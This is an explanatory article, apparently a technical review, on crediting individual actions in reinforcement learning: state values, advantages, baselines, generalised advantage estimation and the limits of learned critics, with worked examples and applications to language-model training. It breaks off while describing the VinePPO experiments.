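# Crediting single actions when their worth depends on the state

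## What does it mean to credit a single action?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by letting it act and then rewarding it based on the results. The reward often comes late and all at once. A chess program receives its reward when the game is won or lost, and a language model working through a long mathematics problem receives one when a checker compares its final answer with the correct one. Training must use that single reward to make some of the agent's many choices more likely and others less likely. The credit assignment problem is working out how much of the reward or blame each choice deserves. It is hardest when the situation in which the agent acted affected the result far more than the action did.

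The problem is old, but it has grown with language models because a single reward now covers much more behaviour. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) traces this growth in a survey of 69 papers on the subject. Training on human preferences, the standard method in 2022 and 2023, dealt with responses of about 500 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Training on hard competition mathematics brought single responses of 10,000 to 30,000 tokens or more. Agents that browse the web or repair software now act over 10 to 100 turns or more, and use hundreds of thousands of tokens, before they receive their single reward.

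In 1961, Marvin Minsky observed that a game such as chess has a definite criterion of success, but "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions". *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) still starts from that sentence. The problem is how a learner should divide the credit for a win among so many decisions. Minsky considered the simplest answer, which is to divide it equally, so that each of a million decisions gets a millionth of the credit. He thought this works only where the parts that receive the credit are sufficiently independent of one another, and that machines made of such parts are correspondingly weak at solving problems.

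Minsky's cautionary example was Friedberg's program-writing machine. It generated random programs of 64 instructions for a very simple simulated computer and ran each on a small task, such as computing the logical AND of two stored bits. After every success, it reinforced each instruction in its position in the program. The machine learned some extremely simple tasks, but took about a thousand times as long as pure chance would have. Minsky attributed this partly to the small steps of the search, which changed one instruction at a time, and more fundamentally to the way the machine assigned credit. It credited instructions individually, but a program succeeds because of groups of instructions, and an instruction that completes one program can make another fail.

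An outcome is weak evidence about any single action that led to it. A chess player can blunder and still win because the opponent fails to notice, or because the position was so favourable that almost any move would have won. A run can also fail because of one fatal decision among forty sound ones. Pignatelli and colleagues describe the difficulty as telling lucky results from those caused by informed decisions. They expect it to grow in more complex environments, because the agent's actions affect a smaller part of the outcome.

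### States, actions and values

The state, s, is the situation in which the agent takes an action. For a language model, it consists of the prompt and everything the model has written or observed since. An action, a, is something the agent can choose to do in that state, and the policy, π, gives the probability π(a|s) that the agent chooses action a in state s. Rewards are numbers the agent receives during the task or at the end. Many tasks give only an outcome reward, which is a single reward for the final result, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

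The return is the total reward from a given moment to the end of the episode, which is one complete run at a task. The sum often discounts later rewards by multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γᵏ, where γ is between 0 and 1. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Barto explains discounting as the mathematically simplest way to deal with tasks that may go on without limit. If every run ends after finitely many steps, as in a mathematics problem with one reward at the end, γ can be 1.

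Credit rests on two averages of the return. The state value, V(s), is the expected return from state s when the agent follows its policy. The action value, Q(s,a), is the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. Since the policy chooses among the actions with given probabilities, V is the weighted average of the action values:

V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s,a)

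The advantage is the difference between the two:

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

An action's advantage measures how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state. The advantages in every state sum to zero when weighted by the policy's probabilities, so some actions can be better than average only if others are worse.

V, Q and A are all expectations, so an action with a positive advantage still has it when a particular run ends badly. A single return isn't enough to determine any of these values, so trainers have to estimate them from many runs or with a learned network.

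### Tokens and turns

A language model's output has no unit of action as obvious as a move in chess. People who train these models commonly treat either each token or each turn as one action.

In the token-level view, every token is an action, so a response of 20,000 tokens is a sequence of 20,000 actions. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far. Choosing a token appends it to that text, which fully determines the next state.

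The turn-level view suits agents that exchange messages with a user or with software tools. *Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) defines the state at each turn as the whole earlier exchange plus the newest input, which may be a user's question or a tool's output. The action is the model's entire response. Text from the environment is part of the state but never an action, because the model did not choose it and should get no credit or blame for it. Token-level training likewise leaves the environment's tokens out of the loss. Zhang adds that the visible text may not be the whole state in such tasks, since the web page or file system behind a tool can hold things the agent has not seen that affect the result. In one software-repair set-up that Zhang cites, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per run, which means about 64 actions to credit at the turn level and thousands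 at the token level.

Some methods instead credit a segment, such as one step of a mathematical derivation. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) uses "action" only for the part of a turn that operates on the environment, not for the reasoning the model writes beforehand, although the training it describes applies to the tokens of both.

The same behaviour can be credited by token or by turn. Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that, with a single reward at the end and no discounting, the advantages of the tokens in a turn add up to the advantage of the turn. Each token before the last extends the text, and its advantage is the resulting change in expected return. The last token's advantage is Q for the complete turn minus the value just before that token. When the advantages are added, the intermediate values cancel, leaving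 Q(s,a) − V(s) for the whole turn. Suppose that a turn of three tokens begins at a value of 0.85, and that the expected return is 0.85 after the first token, 0.91 after the second and 0.90 after the third. The token advantages are 0, +0.06 and −0.01, which add up to the turn's advantage of +0.05.

Dividing an episode into smaller actions therefore locates the credit more precisely but does not add to it. How much this helps depends on where the value of the state changes. Ren and colleagues examined one training run of a search agent, using its critic (a learned network that estimates values) on 2,048 episodes with 16,323 turns. Differences between turns accounted for a median of 89.5 per cent of the variance in the critic's estimates within an episode. This supports using the turn as the main unit in such tasks, but the figure describes one critic's estimates, and a critic may miss real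 differences between tokens.

### An easy task and a hard one

*SeeUPO* (2026) describes a task with a single response as a contextual bandit if the whole response counts as one action. The agent observes a state, takes one action and receives one reward. Even with only one action to credit, the reward can depend far more on the state than on the action.

Suppose a task is equally likely to be easy or hard. In each state, the agent has a good action and a bad one, and its policy picks each half the time. Success brings a reward of 1 and failure 0, so the expected return is the probability of success.

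| State | Action | Q(s,a) | V(s) | A(s,a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Good | 0.9 | 0.85 | +0.05 |
| Easy | Bad | 0.8 | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Hard | Good | 0.2 | 0.15 | +0.05 |
| Hard | Bad | 0.1 | 0.15 | −0.05 |

The good action is better than the bad one by 0.10 in both states, and this difference is the action effect. The easy state is worth 0.70 more than the hard one, whatever the agent does. A bad action in the easy state succeeds with probability 0.8 and a good action in the hard state with probability 0.2, so ranking the two by their results would put the bad action first. Ranking them by Q has the same problem, because Q includes the value of the state as well as the merit of the action, and it is a fair guide only among actions in the same state. The advantage subtracts the state's value from Q, much as trainers subtract a baseline from the return, and it is +0.05 for the good action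 in either state.

A single success is stronger evidence about the state than about the action. Under this policy, half of all runs succeed. A success raises the probability that the run came from the easy state from 50 to 85 per cent, but raises the probability that the action was good only from 50 to 55 per cent. If a trainer kept the successful runs and had the agent imitate them, the agent would be imitating the bad action in 45 per cent of them.

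The same pattern appears in the variance of the outcome, which is 0.25 in total. Differences in state value, the state effect, account for 0.1225 of it, or 49 per cent. The choice between the good and the bad action accounts for 0.0025, or 1 per cent. The remaining half comes from chance in the environment, which determines, for example, whether an attempt with a 0.9 probability of success succeeds. Over many runs the good action does have a higher success rate, 0.55 against 0.45, but only because this policy takes both actions equally often in both states. The comparison would be misleading if the policy saved its good actions for the hard tasks.

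### Context, action and goal

The advantage is one measure of credit among many. To compare them, Pignatelli and colleagues propose a general form, which they call an assignment:

K : C × A × G → Y

An assignment takes a context from the set C, an action from A and a goal from G, and gives the action's influence on the goal as a quantity in Y. This influence is usually a single number, but it can be a distribution of returns.

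The context must include information about the present, such as the current state. It may also include the past, which matters when the agent sees only part of its surroundings, and the future, such as the policy the agent will follow or what actually happened in a finished run. Pignatelli and colleagues define a goal strictly, as an ordering of possible histories by preference, which a reward function can express under mild conditions. An action's credit depends on the goal. A slow, thorough database search may earn a lot of credit when the goal is a correct answer, but count against the agent when the goal is a correct answer within three turns.

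Q and the advantage both fit the form, with the state as the context and a high return as the goal, yet they give different values for the same action. Pignatelli and colleagues describe a trade-off between how well a measure guides policy improvement and how easily an agent can learn it from experience, and they do not claim to settle which function should be called credit. Action values are comparatively easy to learn because they record a statistical association, while a properly causal measure is more robust but much harder to obtain.

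They give a small example in which an agent chooses between two actions in every state, but its first choice alone determines whether the episode ends with a reward of 1 or 0. If the agent chooses correctly, every later action is optimal, because every continuation leads to the reward. But none of these later actions contributes anything, because the alternatives would have led to the same reward. Each has a Q of 1 in a state with a V of 1, so its advantage is zero. After the wrong first choice, Q and V are both 0, so the later actions deserve no blame either. If the agent makes its first choice at random, the starting state has a value of 0.5 and the two first actions have advantages of +0.5 and −0.5. The advantage therefore assigns all the credit to the first choice, whereas Q would give full credit to every later action on the winning branch as well.

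An optimal action can thus deserve no credit. An agent that only needs to win can ignore this, since any policy with the right first move is as good as any other, but the difference matters for a trainer. Zhang contrasts choosing the right programming interface, which may determine whether the whole task succeeds, with formatting the output, which is trivial. An agent may do both perfectly in a successful run, and a method that spreads the final reward evenly reinforces them equally.

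Credit also depends on what the agent does later. Pignatelli and colleagues point out that picking up a key is worth nothing if the policy does not then open the door. Suppose there is a reward of 1 behind the door, and the agent picks up the key half the time and, once it has the key, opens the door with probability 0.1. Picking up the key then has a Q of 0.1 and an advantage of 0.05. If training raises the probability of opening the door to 0.9, the Q becomes 0.9 and the advantage 0.45, although the action itself has not changed. A network that learned the old values will keep producing them until someone retrains it, unless its input includes a description of the policy.

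Finally, there is the alternative. To call an action good is to compare it with something else the agent might have done, and Zhang writes the comparison out:

Δ = E[return after a − return after a′]

Both actions start from the same state, the researcher must declare the distribution that the reference action a′ comes from, and the same rules apply afterward in both branches. A different reference gives a different quantity. In the easy state of the earlier example, the good action is worth +0.10 against the bad one and +0.05 against the half-and-half policy. If the agent learns to take the good action nine times in ten, V rises to 0.89 and the advantages fall to +0.01 for the good action and −0.09 for the bad one, but the gap between them is still 0.10.

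When an agent's first choice decides everything and it always chooses correctly, the value of the starting state is 1 and the advantage of the decisive action is zero, the same as that of the idle steps after it. This is harmless for training, since an action the agent always takes doesn't need to be reinforced further. But it is plainly wrong as an account of which action won the reward. For that, the decisive action has to be compared with the other first action, and it is worth 1 more.

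## How does subtracting the value of the state isolate the action?

Policy gradient methods train an agent by adjusting its policy directly. The policy is a network with parameters θ, and each update moves θ in a direction that should raise the expected return, J. The simplest such method is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams introduced in 1992. It underlies the algorithms now used to train language models.

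Take a task with a single decision, like the easy and hard tasks of the earlier example. In state s the expected return is Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s,a), and only the probabilities in it depend on θ. The gradient is therefore

∇J = Σₐ Q(s,a) ∇π(a|s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s,a) ∇log π(a|s)

The second step uses the identity ∇π = π ∇log π. It turns the gradient into an average over the actions that the policy itself chooses, which a trainer can estimate from experience. The trainer lets the agent act, observes the return G and computes

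ĝ = G ∇log π(a|s)

The vector ∇log π(a|s) is called the score. Moving θ in this direction makes action a more probable, and the return determines how far to move. In a task with many steps, the gradient estimate is the sum of the scores for each action, each multiplied by the return from that action onward, because an action cannot affect earlier rewards.

If success brings 1 and failure 0, REINFORCE makes every action in a successful run more probable and learns nothing from a failed run. One update is then the same as one step of imitating the successful runs, and in the earlier example 45 per cent of those contain the bad action. The remedy is to subtract a baseline b(s) from the return before multiplying by the score. This is legitimate because the baseline adds nothing to the expected update:

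E[b(s) ∇log π(a|s)] = b(s) Σₐ π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) = b(s) Σₐ ∇π(a|s)

= b(s) ∇Σₐ π(a|s) = b(s) ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of the actions always sum to 1, so a push that applies equally to all of them cancels out. Any return G can be split into V(s), which is the same for every action, and the remainder G − V(s). The V(s) part therefore contributes zero to the expected gradient, however large it is. In REINFORCE, it makes individual updates noisy without biasing them, so their average over enough runs still points the right way.

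Han and Hu (2026) make the same point in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* by describing the policy gradient as the covariance between the reward and the score, which does not change when a constant is added to either one.

The proof requires that the baseline not depend on the action whose score it multiplies. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) prove in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* that it may depend on every earlier state and action. It may also depend on separate runs from the same state, which makes group baselines possible. But fitting a network to a batch of returns and then subtracting its predictions from those same returns breaks the condition, because the predictions depend on how each action turned out. A flexible enough network could memorise the batch, and the subtraction would then leave nothing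 to learn from.

Clipping can also invalidate the proof. When runs come from a slightly different policy than the one being trained, trainers correct for the difference by weighting each term by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities. The full ratio preserves the result, but trainers often cap or clip it. Han and Hu show that the weighted score then need not average zero, so adding a constant to every reward can change the expected update.

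### What a perfect baseline removes

The variance of the outcome in the running example has three parts:

Var(G) = Var[V(s)] + E[Var(Q(s,a) | s)] + E[Var(G | s,a)]

The state accounts for 0.1225 of the total variance of 0.25, and the choice of action accounts for 0.0025, as before. The remaining 0.125 is due to luck. A run that succeeds with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.09 or 0.16 here and averages 0.125 over the four cases.

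A perfect state baseline removes all 0.1225 of the variance due to the state and leaves 0.1275. The action's share of the variance rises only from 1 per cent to 2 per cent, because the baseline does not remove the variance due to luck.

Suppose the policy has a single parameter that sets the probability of the good action in both states. At a probability of one half, the score is +0.5 for the good action and −0.5 for the bad one, and the true gradient is 0.025. The table compares how three baselines affect training. Its last column gives how many runs it takes for the standard error of the averaged gradient to fall to the size of the true gradient.

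| Baseline | Weight in easy state (success / failure) | Weight in hard state (success / failure) | Variance of ĝ | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 0.1244 | 199 |
| Constant 0.5 | +0.5 / −0.5 | +0.5 / −0.5 | 0.0619 | 99 |
| V(s) | +0.15 / −0.85 | +0.85 / −0.15 | 0.0313 | 50 |

With V(s) as the baseline, a success gets less credit the more expected it was. In the easy state, the bad action still gets +0.15 in the 80 per cent of runs where it succeeds, but it gets −0.85 in the other 20 per cent. The average is −0.05, which is exactly the action's advantage, and the difference between easy and hard tasks no longer obscures it.

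V(s) is the best possible baseline in this example, but not always. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) calls it the variance-minimising choice, but Pan, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) give a counterexample in *ABC*. An agent has two actions, with fixed rewards of 1 and 0, and chooses the better one 90 per cent of the time, so V is 0.9. Without a baseline, the better action produces an update of 0.1 and the worse one produces none. With V subtracted, the better action produces an update of only 0.01, while the worse one, chosen one time in ten, produces 0.81. The average update is 0.09 either way, but subtracting V makes the variance 64 times as large.

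The baseline that minimises the variance weights each return by the squared length of its score:

b* = E[G ‖∇log π‖²] / E[‖∇log π‖²]

The minimum-variance baseline is 0.1 in the counterexample, where it reduces the variance to zero. It equals V when the size of the score is unrelated to the return, as in the easy and hard tasks, where every score has the same size. Han and Hu argue that language models are often far from this case, because longer responses have larger scores and length tends to correlate with reward. *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline* (2025) derives the minimum-variance baseline for language-model training. V is still a good choice for most purposes, and Schulman and colleagues describe the advantage as giving "almost the lowest possible variance".

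### Baselines that depend on the action

If a baseline that knows the state helps, one that also knows the action might help more. Several groups proposed such baselines in 2017 and 2018. A baseline φ(s,a) does bias the gradient, but the trainer can calculate the bias from the policy and add it back:

ĝ = (G − φ(s,a)) ∇log π(a|s) + ∇Σₐ π(a|s) φ(s,a)

Early papers on action-dependent baselines reported large reductions in variance and faster learning. *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues, 2018) split the variance of the gradient into three terms. The first arises because the trainer samples only one continuation after each action, the second because the agent tries only one action in each state, and the third because it visits a limited number of states.

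| Source of gradient variance | No baseline | V(s) |
|---|---|---|
| One continuation per action | 0.0313 | 0.0313 |
| One action per state | 0.0931 | 0 |
| Limited number of states | 0 | 0 |

The state effect appears in a different term here than in the split of the outcome. The third term measures how much the desired update differs between states, and it is zero here because the desired update is 0.025 in both. The state effect is in the second term, because the value of the state multiplies a score whose sign depends on the action. In the easy state, the average update without a baseline is +0.45 after the good action and −0.40 after the bad one. These nearly cancel over many runs, but a single run gives only one of them.

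An action-dependent baseline can reduce only the second term, and the ideal one, φ = Q, reduces it to zero. In this example, V already does that. In general, an action-dependent baseline can improve on a state baseline only by removing what the state baseline leaves of the second term, so its usefulness depends on how large that remainder is compared with the other two terms.

Tucker and colleagues first measured the variance terms in a simple control task, steering a point mass in two dimensions over 100 steps, where they could calculate the terms almost exactly. The value baseline greatly reduced the variance from the action, leaving it much smaller than the variance from the rest of the run. They then trained two simulated robots, Humanoid and HalfCheetah. With plain discounted returns on Humanoid, most of the variance again came from the rest of the run, and even an ideal action-dependent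 baseline would have made little difference.

Generalised advantage estimation, a less noisy estimate of the return, reduced the variance from the rest of the run enough for an ideal action-dependent baseline to help. But when networks learned the baselines, those given both the state and the action produced about the same variance as those given only the state, and both did much worse than the exact functions. Tucker and colleagues concluded that a more accurate value function would reduce the variance far more than adding the action to the baseline.

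Tucker and colleagues also used the published code to find out why earlier papers had reported gains. Q-Prop, by Gu and colleagues, rescaled the first part of the estimator but not the correction term, which introduced a bias. Once Tucker and colleagues rescaled both, Q-Prop performed about as well as the standard method it was meant to improve. Liu and colleagues had reported variance reductions of up to six orders of magnitude, but their comparison relied on a poorly fitted value function and had no separate state baseline. Adding a state baseline gave a comparable reduction. Liu and colleagues' code also fitted the baseline to the current batch before computing the update, which is the error described above.

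The robot tasks ended after a fixed number of steps, so little reward was left to collect near the end, but the value networks did not take the remaining time into account. Tucker and colleagues had the network predict an average reward per step, multiplied this by the discounted time remaining, and added an offset for the state. This improved learning across their test tasks, while the unbiased action-dependent baseline did not.

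These results are from robot control in 2018. Tucker and colleagues expected that action-dependent baselines might help where one action can decide the outcome, such as stepping off a cliff. Later work also tries to reduce the variance from the rest of the run. In a task where a language model's text fully determines what happens next, the return equals the value of the starting state plus the advantages of all the actions taken. Pan and colleagues therefore also subtract the learned advantages of later actions, and add a correction that keeps the gradient unbiased.

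They tested this on mathematics problems, using models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter critic already trained on about 8.2 million recorded runs. A value baseline reduced the variance of the first update by roughly 30 per cent compared with REINFORCE. Their method reduced it further for the smallest and largest models, but not for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, where the critic made extreme errors in a few states. Action-dependent information can therefore help, but it requires a large, well-trained critic. The comparison does not separate the benefit of predicting later actions from that of predicting the current one.

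### Generalised advantage estimation

All the estimators so far wait for the actual return, which includes the effects of everything that happens after the action. A trainer with a critic can replace part of that wait with a prediction. If V̂ is the critic's estimate of the state value, the temporal-difference residual is

δₜ = rₜ + γV̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ)

The temporal-difference residual compares the reward plus the critic's prediction after one step with the critic's prediction before that step. If the critic is exactly right, the expected residual equals the action's advantage. Chance events in later steps don't affect the residual, so its variance is usually much lower than that of an estimate based on the full return.

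Schulman and colleagues combine this with the full return in generalised advantage estimation, or GAE. It adds up the residuals from the current step onward and gives later ones less weight:

Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The parameter λ is between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, only the first residual remains. At λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, which leaves the discounted return minus V̂(sₜ), the ordinary baselined return. Values in between give a more biased but less noisy estimate than λ = 1.

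An error in the critic's estimate V̂(sₜ) is harmless on average, because the proof allows any function of the state as a baseline. But the next state depends on the action, so an error in V̂(sₜ₊₁) can favour one action over another.

Suppose that in the easy state the good action leads to a position worth 0.90 and the bad action to one worth 0.80, and that the final result comes one step later. The critic wrongly values these positions at 0.82 and 0.86. With no discounting, the expected difference in credit between the good and the bad action is

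(1 − λ)(0.82 − 0.86) + λ(0.90 − 0.80) = −0.04 + 0.14λ

The difference is the correct 0.10 at λ = 1, 0.093 at λ = 0.95, and −0.04 at λ = 0. For any λ below about 0.29 it is negative, so training would favour the bad action, and more data would only make that result more certain unless the critic improved. The errors that cause this are 0.08 and 0.06, which are small compared with the gap of 0.70 between easy and hard tasks. A critic can predict returns well overall and still miss action effects of this size.

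Schulman and colleagues found that intermediate values of λ worked best. For balancing a pole on a cart, the best λ was between 0.92 and 0.99, averaged over 21 runs. For a simulated two-legged robot, it was between 0.96 and 0.99. Using only the first residual caused excessive bias and poor performance. A λ below 1 introduces bias only when the critic is wrong, whereas a discount γ below 1 biases the gradient of the undiscounted return even with a perfect critic, because it gives distant rewards less weight.

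A λ that works well for controlling a robot can give very different results on a long text. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, a response's final residual has a weight of about 5 × 10⁻²³ in the credit for a token 1,000 steps earlier. If the only reward comes at the end, that token's credit depends almost entirely on the critic's estimates for the next few dozen tokens.

### How a baseline restrains the policy

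A baseline is usually used to reduce noise, but it also has other effects. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) showed in *Beyond variance reduction* that gradient noise and the curvature of the objective are not enough to predict how these methods learn. The agent gathers its own data, so each update also changes which actions it tries next.

Mei and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*, worked out the consequences for natural policy gradient, a variant that divides each update by the probability of the sampled action. They began with a single state and a fixed set of actions. Without a baseline, and with positive rewards, every action the agent tries becomes more probable, even a poor one. If the agent happens to sample a poor action many times in a row, the probability of trying anything else shrinks exponentially, and there is a positive probability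 that the agent never tries another action.

Subtracting the state value slows this down. As the policy concentrates on one action, V approaches that action's reward, so the difference between them shrinks, which makes the update smaller. Suppose that in the easy state the policy chooses the bad action 99 per cent of the time and each action always yields its expected return. V is then 0.801. Each time the policy chooses the bad action, subtracting V changes the weight of the update from 0.8 to −0.001, so the action becomes slightly less likely instead of being reinforced.

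Even if the agent keeps drawing the same action, the baseline prevents the combined probability of the other actions from falling faster than 1/t, where t is the number of updates. This decline is slow enough to guarantee that the agent eventually tries another action. Mei and colleagues prove that, with a suitable learning rate, the policy converges to the best action with probability 1, and its shortfall in expected reward shrinks in proportion to 1/t. Lower variance cannot explain this convergence, because the variance of the updates is unbounded with or without the baseline.

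The guarantee can take a long time to have an effect. In one simulation with 20 actions, the best action had an average reward of about 0.97, and the policy began with a probability of 0.88 on the second-best action, which had an average reward of 0.95. The policy needed about 8 million updates to move away from that action. The proofs also assume that the true state values are known, and the analysis of why the baseline works assumes rewards without noise, so neither establishes the same guarantee for a learned critic.

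*Zero Collapse* (2026) reports that a baseline also helps plain REINFORCE on tasks where the reward drops abruptly to zero. Runs that earn nothing contribute nothing to the update unless a positive baseline is subtracted, which makes them count against the actions that led to them. The baseline kept performance much steadier at a low learning rate, but did not prevent failed runs at a rate ten times higher.

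### What subtraction discards

Subtracting V(s) removes any information about how good the state was, so advantages can rank the actions within a state but not the states themselves. The good action has an advantage of +0.05 in both the easy and the hard state, although it succeeds 90 per cent of the time in the easy state and 20 per cent in the hard one.

Schulman and colleagues give a general form of this result. Suppose we add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the state. The value of each state s then falls by Φ(s), and so does the value of every action in s, so the advantages stay the same. If Φ is V itself, every state has a value of zero under the new rewards. Because different state values can produce the same advantages, nobody can recover the values from the advantages alone.

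An agent can still learn to reach good states, because the earlier action that led there gets the credit. Suppose the agent could choose between the easy and the hard task, and at first chose each half the time. The value of that earlier state would be 0.5, so choosing the easy task would have an advantage of +0.35 and choosing the hard one −0.35. If chance assigns the task, none of the agent's actions gets credit for the difference in value between the tasks.

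## What happens to a learned critic when the state matters far more than the action?

Training adjusts a critic to reduce the average squared error between its predictions and the returns that follow. When states differ in value far more than actions do, nearly all of that error comes from wrong estimates of the states' values. The critic's predictions can then become very accurate overall and still give almost no information about which action is better.

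The easy and hard tasks show that a critic's accuracy can be a poor guide to how well it ranks actions. A common measure of accuracy is explained variance, which is 1 minus the ratio of the critic's mean squared error to the variance of its target. The table gives the explained variance of three imaginary critics that predict action values. The true values are 0.9 and 0.8 in the easy state, and 0.2 and 0.1 in the hard one.

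| Critic | Easy state (good / bad action) | Hard state (good / bad action) | Explained variance | Ranking of actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the action | 0.85 / 0.85 | 0.15 / 0.15 | 98% | None |
| Swaps the actions | 0.80 / 0.90 | 0.10 / 0.20 | 92% | Always wrong |
| Misjudges the states | 0.70 / 0.60 | 0.40 / 0.30 | 68% | Always right |

A trainer who chose among these critics by explained variance would put the only useful one last.

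The training loss has the same bias. Actual returns have a variance of 0.25. A critic can remove 0.1225 of that by learning the state values, but only another 0.0025 by also learning the action effect. The noise in an ordinary batch of returns can easily hide such a small improvement.

Most critics in policy gradient methods estimate V rather than Q, but this does not avoid the problem, because generalised advantage estimation still relies on the critic to distinguish between next states that may be nearly identical. This is one reason value-function error mattered so much in Tucker and colleagues' experiments.

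### As the time between decisions shrinks

The sharpest case is an agent that acts many times a second. Leemon Baird described it informally in 1994, and Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, gave a proof. Suppose that a robot's state changes continuously, at a rate F(s,a) that depends on the state and the action. The agent observes the state every δt seconds and holds its chosen action until the next observation. Rewards arrive at a rate of r(s,a) per second, and γ is the discount for one second. Then

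Q(s,a) = r(s,a) δt + γ^(δt) V(s′)

In so short a time the state moves by only about F(s,a) δt. If V is smooth, the value of the next state is therefore about V(s) + ∇V(s)·F(s,a) δt. The discount γ^(δt) is about 1 + δt ln γ. Putting these into the equation and dropping the terms that shrink faster than δt gives

Q(s,a) ≈ V(s) + δt [r(s,a) + ∇V(s)·F(s,a) + V(s) ln γ]

The action appears only inside the bracket, and δt multiplies the bracket. Halving the time between decisions therefore halves the difference in Q between any two actions, while V(s) stays about the same size. In the limit as δt goes to zero, Q equals V for every action and can't be used to choose between them.

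Suppose a state is worth 100 and the better of two actions gains 1 more per second than the other. At 50 decisions a second, the agent holds each action for 0.02 seconds, so the two action values differ by 0.02. A critic with an error of 1 per cent is off by 1, which is 50 times that difference. If its errors for the two actions are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, it ranks the actions correctly 50.6 per cent of the time. This rises to 53 per cent at ten decisions a second and 76 per cent at one.

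The calculation assumes that the critic's errors differ between the actions. A critic that overrates both actions by 1 still ranks them correctly, so only the part of the error that the actions do not share can change the ranking.

Faster decisions reduce the effect of each action, but not the effect of the policy as a whole. Choosing the worse action once loses only 0.02, but the agent makes 50 such choices a second, so choosing at random would lose 0.5 per second compared with always choosing well.

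### Learning the advantage on its own scale

Baird's remedy, advantage updating, is to learn the state value and the advantage separately and to divide the advantage by the time step:

A_δt(s,a) = (Q(s,a) − V(s)) / δt

In the example, the two actions' rescaled advantages differ by 0.02 / 0.02 = 1, and they would differ by 1 at any decision rate. The action value is V(s) + δt A_δt(s,a), so an error in V shifts both actions equally, and δt scales down an error in the advantage. Tallec and colleagues prove that, for smooth problems, the rescaled advantage approaches a limit that still distinguishes better actions from worse ones.

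Baird had tested the idea only on a simple problem with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. Tallec and colleagues built a version for deep networks, which needed several changes. One network could raise V in a state while the other lowered every advantage there to compensate, so the new method subtracts the advantage of the policy's preferred action from all the advantages, which fixes that action's advantage at zero. It also makes the learning rates proportional to δt. If the rates shrink faster than that, the networks stop learning as δt approaches zero, and if they shrink more slowly, the parameters can grow without limit. Random actions that last only a few milliseconds average out and hardly move the robot, so the method explores by adding noise that varies smoothly over time.

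In simulated control tasks, with five runs per setting, the new method performed reasonably at every time-step length tested on a pendulum, a two-legged walker and a four-legged "ant". Deep deterministic policy gradient, a standard method based on action values, got worse on the ant and more erratic on the pendulum as the time step shrank. On HalfCheetah, another simulated robot, it was unclear whether the new method's performance was independent of the time step, and the results for balancing a pole were too noisy to interpret.

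The proof requires a smooth value function, which some tasks don't have. A pendulum moving slightly too slowly to swing upright must go back for another swing, so when its speed is near the threshold, a very brief action can change the return greatly. Rescaling also doesn't remove the noise from a random environment. Tallec and colleagues note that in such environments the variance of the rescaled learning signal typically grows in proportion to 1/δt.

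### Dueling networks and wider action gaps

Dueling networks, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2015, resemble advantage updating. One branch estimates the state value, another estimates the advantages, and the network adds them to produce Q. The value branch can learn from every action, and its errors shift Q equally for all actions in a state. But training still fits the sum to the return, which Tallec and colleagues point out leaves the scale of the problem unchanged. In the example, the advantage branch must still learn outputs that differ by 0.02 from a prediction error that also contains all the noise in estimating a value of 100.

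Another approach is to make the differences between actions larger. The action gap is the difference in value between the best and second-best actions in a state. If a critic's error for each action is less than half the gap, the critic still ranks the best action first. Farahmand (2011), in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, used this to explain how an agent can act well on poor value estimates when most gaps are large. For a gap of 0.02, the guarantee requires errors below 0.01, which is 0.01 per cent of the state's value.

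Advantage learning, a later method of Baird's, widens the gap by changing what the critic learns to predict. Bellemare and colleagues (2016), in *Increasing the Action Gap*, write it as an extra penalty in the update:

Q(s,a) ← r + γV(s′) − κ[V(s) − Q(s,a)]

Here V(s) is the largest action value in the state and κ is between 0 and 1. The penalty is zero for the best action, whose value does not change, and it lowers the values of the others at every update. When the values settle, each action's distance from the best is 1/(1 − κ) times its true size. With κ = 0.9, the gap of 0.02 becomes 0.2. Bellemare and colleagues proved that a family of such updates widens the gap without changing the best action.

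That guarantee holds only for exact values. If the critic persistently favours the wrong action, the update magnifies the mistake by the same factor of ten. The update does help when errors are independent from one update to the next, because they partly cancel. With two actions and κ = 0.9, such errors grow by a factor of only 2.3, so the gap becomes about 4.4 times as large relative to the noise. In the example, that raises the chance of ranking the actions correctly only from 50.6 to 52.5 per cent, though a wider gap is useful to a critic that can already almost tell the actions apart.

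### How well critics rank steps of reasoning

Tallec and colleagues expected the same difficulty wherever a return builds up from many small actions. A language model that writes one token at a time is one example. Crediting a token means comparing the critic's estimates for two texts that differ by one token.

The usual method for training language models with a critic is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) tested the critics that PPO produces. They trained two models, RhoMath with 1.1 billion parameters and DeepSeekMath with 7 billion, on grade-school problems from the GSM8K dataset and competition problems from the MATH dataset. To find the true value of a partly written solution, they had the model complete it 256 times and took the fraction of correct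 answers.

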